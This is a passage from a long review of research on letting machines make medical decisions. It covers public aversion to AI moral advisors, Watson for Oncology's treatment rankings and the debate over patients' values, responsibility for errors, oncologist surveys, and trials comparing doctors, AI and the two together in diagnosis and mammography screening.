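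| Participants | Delegated when they could choose an AI | Delegated when they could choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students in Germany | 17% | 6.75% |
| Broader samples in Germany and the United States | 27.8% | 18.3% |

Most people in every group kept the decision, but those who wanted to give it up were more willing to give it to an AI than to a person. In the second experiment, the donation was hypothetical for some participants. Making it real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who could use the AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people convinced themselves that the AI was capable because they wanted to be rid of the responsibility.

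A simpler explanation for part of this is that people who delegated to the AI may have sincerely believed it would decide better than the human delegate, an ordinary participant with no special knowledge of charities. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while only 4% of those who delegated to a person said the same of their delegate. Bigman and Gray compared the machine with a doctor, an officer or an expert committee. A patient choosing between a cancer program and an oncologist is closer to their comparison, but an oncologist tired of hard choices may be closer to Hüholt and Szech's participants.

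### Trust in a moral advisor

*Capable but Amoral?* (2022), by Suzanne Tolmeijer and other researchers, compared a human expert with an AI, each either advising participants on an ethical decision or making it for them. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. They held the AI less responsible than the human, and placed some of the responsibility on the people who had programmed and sold it.

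Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of moral trust. Experiments described earlier found that people follow moral advice from an AI about as much as advice from a person, but this does not mean they think equally well of both advisors. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) asked about trust directly in four studies with 2,604 people.

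In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, people hiding from soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby who would give them away. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one person. A human or AI advisor recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong. Human and AI advisors gave the same reasons for each recommendation.

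Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. They distrusted utilitarian advice most clearly when the death was a means of saving the others, as with the baby. Part of this distrust came from disagreement with the advice, but even after Myers and Everett accounted for what each participant would have done, participants still had more trust in advisors who rejected the sacrifice.

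The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about helping strangers, such as whether to spend a week building houses for people in need or looking after one's lonely mother. In these cases, participants no longer distrusted the utilitarian advisor after the analysis adjusted for whether they agreed with the advice. They still distrusted an advisor who recommended killing, and their trust fell more when that advisor was a human than when it was an AI. Participants had expected the AI to give utilitarian advice, so they were less surprised when it did.

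In both studies, people who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who agreed with a human's advice, as though the AI had been right by luck. Giving good advice in a few cases might therefore do little to build trust in an AI. The distrust of utilitarian advice may not apply to the choice between treatments A and B, which affects only one patient. But a patient might still assume that a program considered only the numbers, which would be true if it ranked treatments by survival alone.

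### What public aversion can justify

Bigman and Gray thought that scientists and policymakers, to the extent that they care about public opinion, should consider carefully how much autonomy to give machines in moral decisions. This leaves open how much they ought to care. Public aversion could be a reason not to let machines decide, a bias to correct, or only a fact to plan around.

Turning down a machine looks most like a bias when the machine would serve people's own aims better. If the 28% who kept the doctor wanted only the highest chance of success, they made a mistake, and a clear comparison of the doctor's and the machine's records might help them. Meehl's complaint about less accurate forecasts also applies here.

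But many people object because they think a machine can't feel, which is reasonable to think of a statistics program, and they may also think that whoever decides about a life should be able to feel. This objection doesn't rest on a mistake about success rates. Weizenbaum and Moor disagreed about it. More accurate machines wouldn't settle their disagreement, and neither would a survey, which can show how many people hold a moral view but not whether the view is correct.

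Public aversion can still affect legitimacy, or who has the right to decide. A parole board uses power on the public's behalf over prisoners who can't take their case elsewhere. If most people, including prisoners, would refuse to let a machine replace the board, a government that installed one anyway would deny them a say in who rules over them. This argument doesn't depend on the public being right about machines, just as an election's legitimacy doesn't depend on voters picking the best candidate.

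The argument needs evidence of people's considered opinions, and these experiments provide little. Support for HealthComp went from 7% to 72% when one number changed. Bigman and Gray's participants were bystanders from two countries, and the researchers wondered whether people would answer differently if their own child needed the operation or if robots were more familiar in their country. A government that wanted to rely on public opinion would have to show the people it governs the comparison before asking them.

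Majorities can also be unjust. A hospital should not keep a good surgeon out of the operating theatre because most patients dislike her religion. Refusing a machine does the machine no wrong, but it can wrong patients who would have done better with the machine's decision. Under Bonnefon and his co-authors' rule for weighing expert and public opinion, the public's view of machine judges should carry some weight because experts are divided, unless that view comes from prejudice. Public opinion should carry less weight when experts agree that a machine prevents many deaths and the public's objection rests on a misunderstanding.

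Disapproval of a machine's decision is a weaker reason against letting machines decide than an objection to having a machine decide at all. If it is right to turn off Andy's life support when a senior physician recommends it, it doesn't become wrong when a machine recommends it on equally good evidence. If people doubt that the evidence is equally good, the hospital should test the machine's prognoses.

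Whatever its moral weight, aversion to machine decisions affects what people do. Bigman and Gray compared it with opposition to vaccines, which shapes behaviour and policy even when it is misplaced. Patients who distrust a program might avoid the hospital that uses it, and the hospital has to plan for that without having to decide whether the distrust is justified.

Public opinion matters much less when one patient is choosing between treatments A and B. She can refuse to let a program choose for her, for the same reason that she can refuse either treatment, even if everyone else would let it choose. If her neighbour is one of the four in a hundred people who would rather leave the decision to the machine, the discomfort of the other 96 is not a good enough reason to stop him.

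## Cancer treatment: from Watson for Oncology to the present

Even if a patient can refuse to let a program choose her treatment, she may find it hard to refuse the program's influence on her oncologist's suggestions, especially if she doesn't know about that influence. This became a practical problem in 2015, when IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients.

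IBM's engineers developed Watson with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who trained it on the treatments they themselves would recommend. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, describe how it worked:

1. Watson took facts from the patient's record, such as her age, the type and stage of her cancer, her test results and her other illnesses.
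2. The doctor checked these facts and added any that were missing.
3. Watson analysed the case using its training and a library of more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks.
4. It listed treatments in three groups: green for recommended, amber for consideration and red for not recommended. It ranked them by disease-free survival.
5. For each treatment, the doctor could open the supporting studies and a list of side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

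Disease-free survival measures how long patients live after treatment without signs of the cancer. A treatment can improve this measure by delaying the cancer's return without lengthening life. The measure also leaves out lasting harms, such as the loss of a voice. Doctors could read about side effects in Watson's list of treatments, but side effects did not determine its order.

### What agreement with doctors can show

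IBM gave hospitals two reasons to use Watson. The first was that it could read 200 million pages in three seconds and detect patterns that people might have missed. The second was that it agreed with doctors in most cases, which would leave them free to care for patients. Di Nucci and his co-authors call the first reason strategic, because the hospital hands over a task to have it done better, and the second economic, because the hospital has the task done about as well for less money.

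Most of the published evidence came from comparing Watson's list of treatments with the choice of the specialists on a hospital's tumour board. An early study in India found agreement in 96.4% of lung cancers, 92.7% of rectal cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers. A study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall. IBM had helped to fund the Indian study, and some IBM employees were co-authors of the Thai one.

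Both studies counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was in Watson's green or amber group. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) includes seven studies with complete data, which show how much this definition affects the agreement rate.

| Where the doctors' choice appeared in Watson's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.2% |
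| For consideration | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not available in Watson | 110 | 6.3% |

Agreement was therefore 84% with the amber group included and 55% without it. Even 55% is a lenient measure, because the green group could contain several treatments. The studies could not show how often doctors would have ordered the same treatment as Watson if a hospital had let it order its first choice without their approval.

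Agreement also varied between hospitals. For colorectal cancer, it was 91% among 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, but only 66.9% among the 175 patients in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*. In the second group, Watson marked a fifth of the doctors' choices red. Some disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites Chinese research on breast and lung cancer in which cost was the main reason for disagreement. The Thai doctors sometimes preferred guidelines from outside the United States.

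Suppose, to simplify, that every patient has one best treatment, and that doctors choose it for 70 patients in 100. If a program names the same treatment as the doctors for 90 of the 100, it is right for at least 60 patients and at most 80. If it agrees with them for only 55, it could be right for as few as 25 or as many as 85. High agreement therefore shows that a program is neither much worse nor much better than the doctors. Di Nucci and colleagues also point out that a program that outperforms doctors must sometimes disagree with them. Agreement can therefore support IBM's economic reason but not its strategic one.

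When Watson and a tumour board disagreed, nobody had an independent way to tell which was right. A program that reads scans can be tested on patients whose diagnosis doctors have since confirmed. But a patient usually gets one treatment, and no one sees how she would have done on the other. Randomised trials are the best substitute, though many patients differ from those in any trial. The difficulty of establishing the right treatment was partly why IBM had used the opinions of the New York oncologists. High agreement in India may have shown mainly that Indian specialists would treat most patients as specialists in New York would.

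Agreement can also rise because doctors follow the program. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of programs for cancer care, includes a breast cancer program called OncoDoc2. Doctors' decisions matched its advice 72.9% of the time when they worked without it and 93.4% when they used it. The increase is an improvement if the advice was good, which these percentages don't measure.

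In 2018, news media reported that, according to IBM's internal documents, Watson had often given "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Even a program that agrees with doctors about 90 patients in 100 could recommend something dangerous for several of the other ten. Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, tried Watson and decided against adopting it, partly because agreement with doctors was poor. Hospitals in South Korea, where some studies found agreement of only about 40%, also turned it down. The level of agreement doesn't prove whether advice is good or bad, but oncologists who had to investigate more than half of Watson's recommendations would not have saved much time. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

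### McDougall and Di Nucci on whose values count

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that a program like Watson could return medicine to the days when doctors decided what was good for their patients, except that now a computer would decide. Her objection would have applied even if Watson had predicted every patient's disease-free survival perfectly.

McDougall starts from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose together because the best treatment depends partly on what the patient values. Watson ranked treatments by a value that no one had asked the patient about. It didn't alert the patient or the doctor to this, so they could easily mistake the ranking for the correct answer. They could discuss the patient's wishes afterwards, but McDougall thought that was too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking. Instead,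 the patient would be reacting to a ranking based on someone else's values.

McDougall wanted such programs to be made "value-flexible" rather than abandoned. They would record what matters to each patient and rank the treatments accordingly. Such a program might even improve on ordinary care, because doctors often fail to ask patients what matters to them. Designers had already developed methods for building values into technology, but mostly values that a whole community shares. Those methods can't settle the choice between A and B for two patients who want different things.

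Adding this to Watson at the last step would have been hard, because its trainers had taught it their treatment preferences, which already included their own trade-offs between survival and harm. If they had put a voice-saving treatment in the red group, asking the singer what she valued and then re-sorting the green group would not have helped her. A value-flexible program needs separate predictions of survival and of each serious harm so that it can weigh them by the patient's priorities.

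The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in the same journal that year. Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, made three objections:

- Watson was machine learning and not AI, and calling it AI made it sound more threatening than it was.
- Programs that learn from large amounts of data are especially good at taking individual differences into account, and could include patients' values better than overworked oncologists do.
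- Watson only gave advice based on evidence, while the doctor and patient made the decision.

The first objection has little bearing on McDougall's argument, which would apply equally to a printed table that ranked treatments by survival. The second is close to her own proposal. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that systems like Watson brought opportunities as well as risks. Di Nucci was right that a future version might use patients' values, but the existing version ranked treatments by disease-free survival.

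His third objection is the important one. Watson had no power to order a treatment, so it was an advisor. But besides supplying evidence, it sorted treatments into recommended and not recommended and ranked them, which requires a judgement about which outcomes matter. Di Nucci accepted part of this a year later. With Jensen and Tupasela, he noted that Watson supported the doctor's decision partly by producing its own prioritised list. They concluded that hospitals could use it in many ways, from giving it very little influence to letting it determine what doctors recommended.

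Di Nucci also pointed out that doctors have always been able to pressure patients through the order in which they present options. McDougall's ideal of shared decision-making is no easier for a tired oncologist to meet than for a program. But a patient can ask an oncologist why she prefers surgery. Di Nucci and his co-authors imagine a doctor who answers, "It was Watson's first choice." They think this may be worse than "It's my first choice", because the patient can't challenge an absent program.

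He ended his reply by worrying that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is hard to reconcile with his second objection, in which he praised programs for being able to include it. A ranking by disease-free survival is not purely medical either, because it also contains a value judgement. His concern about opacity was reasonable, though. If the program combined survival and the patient's values into one score, the oncologist could not tell whether treatment B came first because it worked better or because the patient wanted to keep her voice. The program could avoid this by showing the predictions first and applying her values in a separate, visible step.

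Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed replacing some of this argument with evidence. Researchers who study decision aids for patients, such as leaflets that compare treatments, measure "value-congruence", or how well the chosen treatment fits what the patient says she values. They could use the same measure to compare patients whose doctors use a ranking program with patients whose doctors don't. If the patients who most wanted to keep their voices chose surgery more often when a program had ranked it first, that would support McDougall's fear. Measuring how often the program and the doctors agree could not reveal this, because both might recommend surgery without taking the patient's wish into account.

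### Who is responsible in a digital tumour board

*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) considers a later kind of program, a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. A neural network trained on doctors' past decisions scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment for a new patient and shows the doctors similar earlier cases. Each score is based on the probability that doctors would choose that treatment, so this program too learns to imitate them.

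In one of their examples, the program recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy. The patient's health makes surgery risky, and it does her serious harm. They add that her doctor might have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the program had always been right before. There are then three different questions about responsibility:

- **Causal:** What produced the bad recommendation? It might have been unrepresentative records, a mistake in collecting the data, the way the network learned, or the way the doctor used it. Even the designers may be unable to trace it.
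- **Moral:** Who should have acted differently? Candidates include the doctor, the developers, the company that supplied the program and the hospital that installed it.
- **Legal:** Who has to compensate the patient? In Germany it could be the doctor who treated her, the medical director, the hospital or all of them, depending on their contracts.

Each question may have a different answer. Records with too few patients like the patient herself could have caused the error, the doctor could be to blame for ignoring her own judgement, and the hospital could have to pay. Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility. They think a responsibility gap arises when people manage the diffusion badly. They recommend monitoring and correcting the program, involving patients in its design, and setting up procedures for handling mistakes, which could include a shared compensation fund.

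A shared fund would help most when no one can trace the cause, because the patient would not have to prove whose mistake it was. It would do less to prevent the next mistake, because everyone would pay a little whatever happened. The hospital would therefore also need someone whose job is to find out why the surgery went ahead.

One response to the causal problem is to require programs to explain their recommendations. Bleher and Braun discuss an argument by the philosopher Alex London that accuracy matters more. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either, because they draw on experience and association, and most patients take a drug without knowing its biochemistry. But people can rely on a drug they don't understand because trials have measured what it does. There was no comparable measure for treatment advice, so Di Nucci and his co-authors thought doctors had to be able to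 check Watson's reasons. London's argument would be much stronger for a program that a randomised trial had shown to give patients better results by their own standards.

### What oncologists said they would do

*Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 204 oncologists from 37 US states, conducted between November 2022 and July 2023. About 85% said that oncologists must be able to explain an AI program that helps choose treatments before it is used in the clinic, but only 23% said that patients must be able to explain it too. About 81% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, compared with 56% for diagnosis. That difference makes sense if choosing a treatment involves the patient's values in a way that reading a scan does not.

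Oncologists in the survey also said what they would do if a program approved by the US Food and Drug Administration selected a different treatment from the one they had planned to recommend. The most common answer, from 37%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. The odds that oncologists would replace their own recommendation with the program's were about three times as high at academic hospitals and clinics as elsewhere.

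Hantel and colleagues found some of these answers paradoxical, because many oncologists would ask patients to choose between recommendations without expecting them to understand the program. Whether this is a problem depends on the reason for the disagreement. If the program recommends treatment A because it gives more weight to survival, while the oncologist prefers treatment B because it avoids lasting harm, the patient is the right person to decide, and she doesn't need to know how a neural network works. But if their estimates of how many patients survive with A differ, letting her decide means asking her to settle a medical question that her oncologist couldn't. An oncologist who doesn't know why the program recommended A can't tell which kind of disagreement it is.

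Oncologists were more willing to accept duties than legal responsibility. About 77% thought they should protect patients from biased programs, but only 28% felt confident judging how representative a program's data were. Most (91%) said developers should be responsible for legal problems arising from AI, while 47% named doctors and 43% hospitals (they could name more than one). In Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications*, Hantel asked whether an AI that made treatment decisions would need a licence, as a doctor does, and who would be accountable for its recommendations.

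Few of the oncologists had faced the situations they gave opinions on, and more than half had no training in AI. Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven specialists in cancer imaging for *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*. They found that the specialists' trust depended less on their general attitude to AI than on their experience of being able to contest its results, which they wanted to supervise personally. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but an oncologist who has caught a program's mistakes has at least some basis for judging when to trust it.

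### Decision tools that include more than survival

By 2025, a European project called 4D PICTURE was developing tools much closer to what McDougall had asked for. They are meant for people with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma. For each treatment, they will predict side effects and aspects of quality of life, such as sexual well-being, as well as survival. The project is also analysing what patients have written about their experiences, to help others talk about what matters to them.

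*Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, by Bak, Hartman and colleagues, reviews the ethical problems of this project, in which several of them work as ethicists. They point out that even a program that only predicts contains value judgements. Two developers with the same data will build different models because each has to make choices, for example about whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Like doctors, developers often prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, which makes overtreatment more likely.

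The layout of the options can also affect what patients choose. Treatment for prostate cancer often causes complications, and some of these cancers grow so slowly that it is reasonable to monitor them and postpone treatment. Bak and colleagues cite evidence that people divide their attention equally among the options they see. If a screen shows monitoring, surgery and radiation side by side, monitoring would get a third of the patient's attention. If the screen first asks whether to have treatment at all, monitoring would get half. Neither layout is neutral, which casts doubt on Di Nucci's hope that the supposed neutrality of algorithms might protect patients from biased advice. Bak and colleagues think designers should usually influence the choice as little as possible, but may sometimes nudge patients towards a beneficial option that doctors tend to neglect.

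In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, the philosopher Anne Gerdes defends ranked lists against McDougall. She argues that a patient who gets an unranked list will ask her doctor to compare the treatments pair by pair until she is exhausted. With five treatments there are ten pairs. A ranking reduces that burden, and the patient can still change the order to suit her values. Her example is XDECIDE, in which a program ranks the treatments and human experts discuss them before a report goes to the patient and her oncologist, who can each say which treatment they prefer.

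This is a good argument for ranking the treatments, but not for ranking them by survival. A program could first ask the singer whether keeping her voice matters most to her and, if so, rank the treatments by that, which would spare her just as many comparisons. Gerdes also suggests that a ranking can reflect what a rational person would think best for herself. But rational people disagree about how much a voice matters, so the program would still have to ask each patient about her priorities.

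Gerdes accepts rankings but opposes letting AI decide alone, even if it comes to outperform doctors. She fears that medicine would then treat patients as statistical risks rather than as individuals. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela were a little more open to the idea. They thought there might be reason to give Watson more control if reliable evidence showed that it predicted patients' outcomes significantly better than doctors did, but in 2020 they saw no such evidence.

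### A copilot in November 2026

Doctors now use AI advice on a scale that Watson never reached. OpenEvidence, a company whose program answers medical questions with references, counts nearly 65% of US physicians as users, and they send it about two million queries a day. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026), a report published that November on a conference panel, gives these figures. The four panellists were an OpenEvidence executive and three people from oncology practices or practice networks. They agreed that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them.

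Much of the discussion was about liability. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist at Tennessee Oncology, would never let an AI agent place orders for her, because she thinks she should be responsible for any order with her name on it. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology said that a contract his organisation had recently signed with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor. If such terms spread, the legal risk will fall on practices and doctors, although 91% of the oncologists in the earlier survey thought developers should bear at least some of it. Liability gives a practice a good reason to keep a doctor in charge, but it isn't evidence that the doctor decides better. A law that made developers liable would remove much of this reason without changing any program's advice.

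The panel's other reasons concerned safety. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network would not adopt a system unless people could trace how it reached its recommendations. He also worried that a program that sorts patients' reports of their symptoms could fail to pass on a serious one, endangering the patient and leaving her doctor liable. Blakely feared that doctors who relied on AI completely would lose their skills, and compared them to her children, who can't find their way without GPS. This objection applies equally to a copilot and to a machine that decides alone because, as Bainbridge warned, people who follow advice also stop practising. Blakely herself uses OpenEvidence for cancers she rarely saw before she worked in a rural area. Its advice can help her most with those cancers, though her lack of experience with them probably also makes it harder for her to judge whether the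 advice is right.

Samyukta Mullangi, the OpenEvidence executive, came closest to dissenting. She proposed weighing each task's value against its risk, and thought some autonomy could be justified for daily check-ins that clinics have no staff to make, or for adjusting a drug dose under a fixed protocol. This proposal is modest, since some intensive care machines were already adjusting doses without approval in the early 1990s. It is also sensible where the protocol's decisions depend little on a patient's values and someone checks for missed warnings. Mullangi's company sells AI to doctors, but Indurlal, whose organisation would bear the risk, also accepted autonomy for clerical tasks where staff can correct mistakes. No panellist proposed letting a program choose a patient's main cancer treatment, and Bilbrey did not expect autonomous clinical decisions within five years.

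Economic questions were as prominent as ethical ones. Bilbrey asked whether a tool brought in revenue, saved money or improved quality of life enough to justify its cost. He expected practices to use AI first to reduce paperwork and then, over the next two to three years, to use it much more for advice on clinical decisions. A practice that chose software to recommend treatments by these three tests could easily buy it without asking how it ranked them.

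Patients now bring AI advice of their own. Blakely described one who refused an iron preparation because a chatbot had warned of low phosphate, a complication Blakely said she had never seen. Low phosphate is a known side effect of some iron infusions, and doctors can miss it if they don't test for it, so her experience doesn't show that the chatbot was wrong. Even if the warning was correct, whether the patient was right to refuse depended on how likely the complication was with that preparation, and on whether the patient would rather risk it or go without the iron.

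## Trials, pilots and laws on machines deciding alone, 2018 to 2026

The oncology practices that wanted AI only as a copilot cited safety as one reason. When a task has a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, researchers can test whether keeping a doctor in charge makes care safer. They compare the doctor alone, the machine alone, and the doctor with the machine's help.

### The doctor, the machine, or both

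In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz published *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment in which professional radiologists estimated how likely it was that chest X-rays showed particular problems. There were four conditions: the radiologists saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, counts 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays. In one of the experiment's three designs, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition.

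The clinical history made radiologists more accurate. The AI's estimates did so only when they were confident, and made radiologists less accurate when they were uncertain. Agarwal and his co-authors attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own and treating it as independent evidence. If both estimates indicate pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement adds much less than a second, unrelated sign would. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

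Language models produced an even wider gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and others gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the doctors were fully trained and 24 were residents, and each had an hour for up to six cases. Experts marked the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4.

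GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, although on its own it scored far higher than they did. A second group of researchers suspected that the doctors had not known how to use it. For *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, they built a version that gave its own diagnosis and pointed out where it differed from the clinician's.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
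|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and others, 2024 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 (average score) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who gave an opinion first | 90% |

The new design helped, and the remaining gap between the assisted clinicians and the AI could be due to chance, but the clinicians did not outperform the AI. Both trials also favoured the AI because someone had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such research, notes that nobody tested why the doctors in the first trial failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

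Another trial tested a task closer to choosing a treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage five patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than those without it. The questions had no clear right answer, so experts agreed beforehand on what deserved marks. The trial therefore shows that GPT-4 brought doctors closer to those experts' judgement, which, as with MYCIN and METHAD, is weaker evidence than a patient's recovery.

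The most general evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

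Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, for which AI agents find and analyse the studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

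The second comparison is less reliable than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It is also demanding, because the researchers used whichever score was higher, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. Even so, a hospital that compares its doctors with and without a program could see a real improvement and never learn that the program alone would have done better.

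### Why a doctor can lower a good machine's accuracy

A doctor who can overrule a machine changes its results in two ways: she corrects some of its mistakes, and she spoils some of its right answers. Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *f* the share of its mistakes that the doctor fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Together they get the following share right:

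*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

The doctor improves on the machine only if (1 − *a*) × *f* is greater than *a* × *s*. Suppose she fixes half of its mistakes (*f* = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of its right answers (*s* = 0.1). If the machine is right in 60 cases out of 100 (*a* = 0.6), she fixes 20 and spoils 6, so together they get 74 right. If it is right in 90, she fixes 5 and spoils 9, so they get only 86. Her skill is the same in both examples, but with the better machine there are fewer mistakes for her to fix and more right answers for her to spoil. At 90% accuracy, *f* has to be more than nine times *s* for her to improve on the machine.

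This is a numerical example of Meehl's broken-leg problem, and it fits what Vaccaro and her co-authors found. A doctor whose automation bias leads her to accept every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the machine deciding alone, but the hospital is then paying for a check she doesn't make.

Researchers learn more about when doctors overrule an AI if they ask for each doctor's own diagnosis before showing the AI's and asking for a final decision. The seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) all used this order, so researchers can count how often the AI's advice changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often it changed a wrong answer to a right one.

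Outside experiments, doctors' readiness to overrule a machine can change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of its alerts and 97% of its all-clears. They rejected 30% of the alerts at first, but only 12% by the second year.

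The fall in rejections resembles what Friedman and Kahn had predicted for APACHE, but it doesn't prove that they were right to worry, because the radiologists may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually correct. Deaths among patients did not change. However, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and people with less time per scan have more reason to accept an alert. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the alerts to accepting nearly all of them.

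### Giving some cases to the machine and the rest to the doctor

If doctors often use a machine's advice badly, a hospital could instead divide the cases between the doctors and the machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI is confident about 70 scans out of 100. It gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the other 30, while a radiologist gets 85% right in both groups. The radiologist alone would be right about 85 scans and the AI alone about 87. If the AI took the 70 and the radiologist took the 30, they would be right about 94.

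The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. Vaccaro and her colleagues found in 2026 that results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. Participants in the Dutch pandemic experiment had also done best when they shared out the patients.

Mammography is the best-tested example. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women have no cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

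*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the results of a trial of AI-supported screening. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group. AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44% without significantly increasing false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, the kind doctors want to find early, though some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. In the AI-supported group, 12% fewer women developed a cancer between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was no worse.

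In MASAI, the AI alone decided how many people would look at each mammogram, but a person still looked at every one, so the trial did not test an AI deciding alone about cancer. Radiologists also saw the AI's findings, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of the AI's advice.

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, Karin Dembrower and her colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read. Whenever a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, radiologists met to decide whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

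| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Here adding radiologists to the AI did help, perhaps because nobody could overrule a warning before the group had discussed it. A radiologist who missed a tumour therefore could not cancel the AI's alert on their own. The results in the "AI alone" row also depend on radiologists, who made the final decision on every woman the AI flagged.

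Other evidence on AI reading alone is more mixed. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for European breast radiologists, describes one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in test conditions, but notes that AI was only about as good as radiologists' actual readings in screening programmes. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newest version of one AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found. If the AI alone had cleared every mammogram with a lower score, it would have missed the other 6.5%. The older version would have missed 12.9%, so a division of cases that is reasonable for one version may not be for another.

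Whether to let AI read mammograms alone also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* modelled several arrangements. AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 under double reading, but it produced 4,097 false positives and cost more. Having AI assist radiologists looked best economically. Women might reasonably prefer different arrangements depending on whether they fear an unnecessary biopsy or a missed tumour more, but a screening programme has to choose one for everyone.

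The cost of a doctor's time also affects how cases are divided between doctors and AI. *OmniMechanism Design* includes a charge for every X-ray a radiologist reads, with or without AI, so the higher the charge, the more cases should go to the AI alone. Hospitals therefore have to consider cost as well as accuracy.

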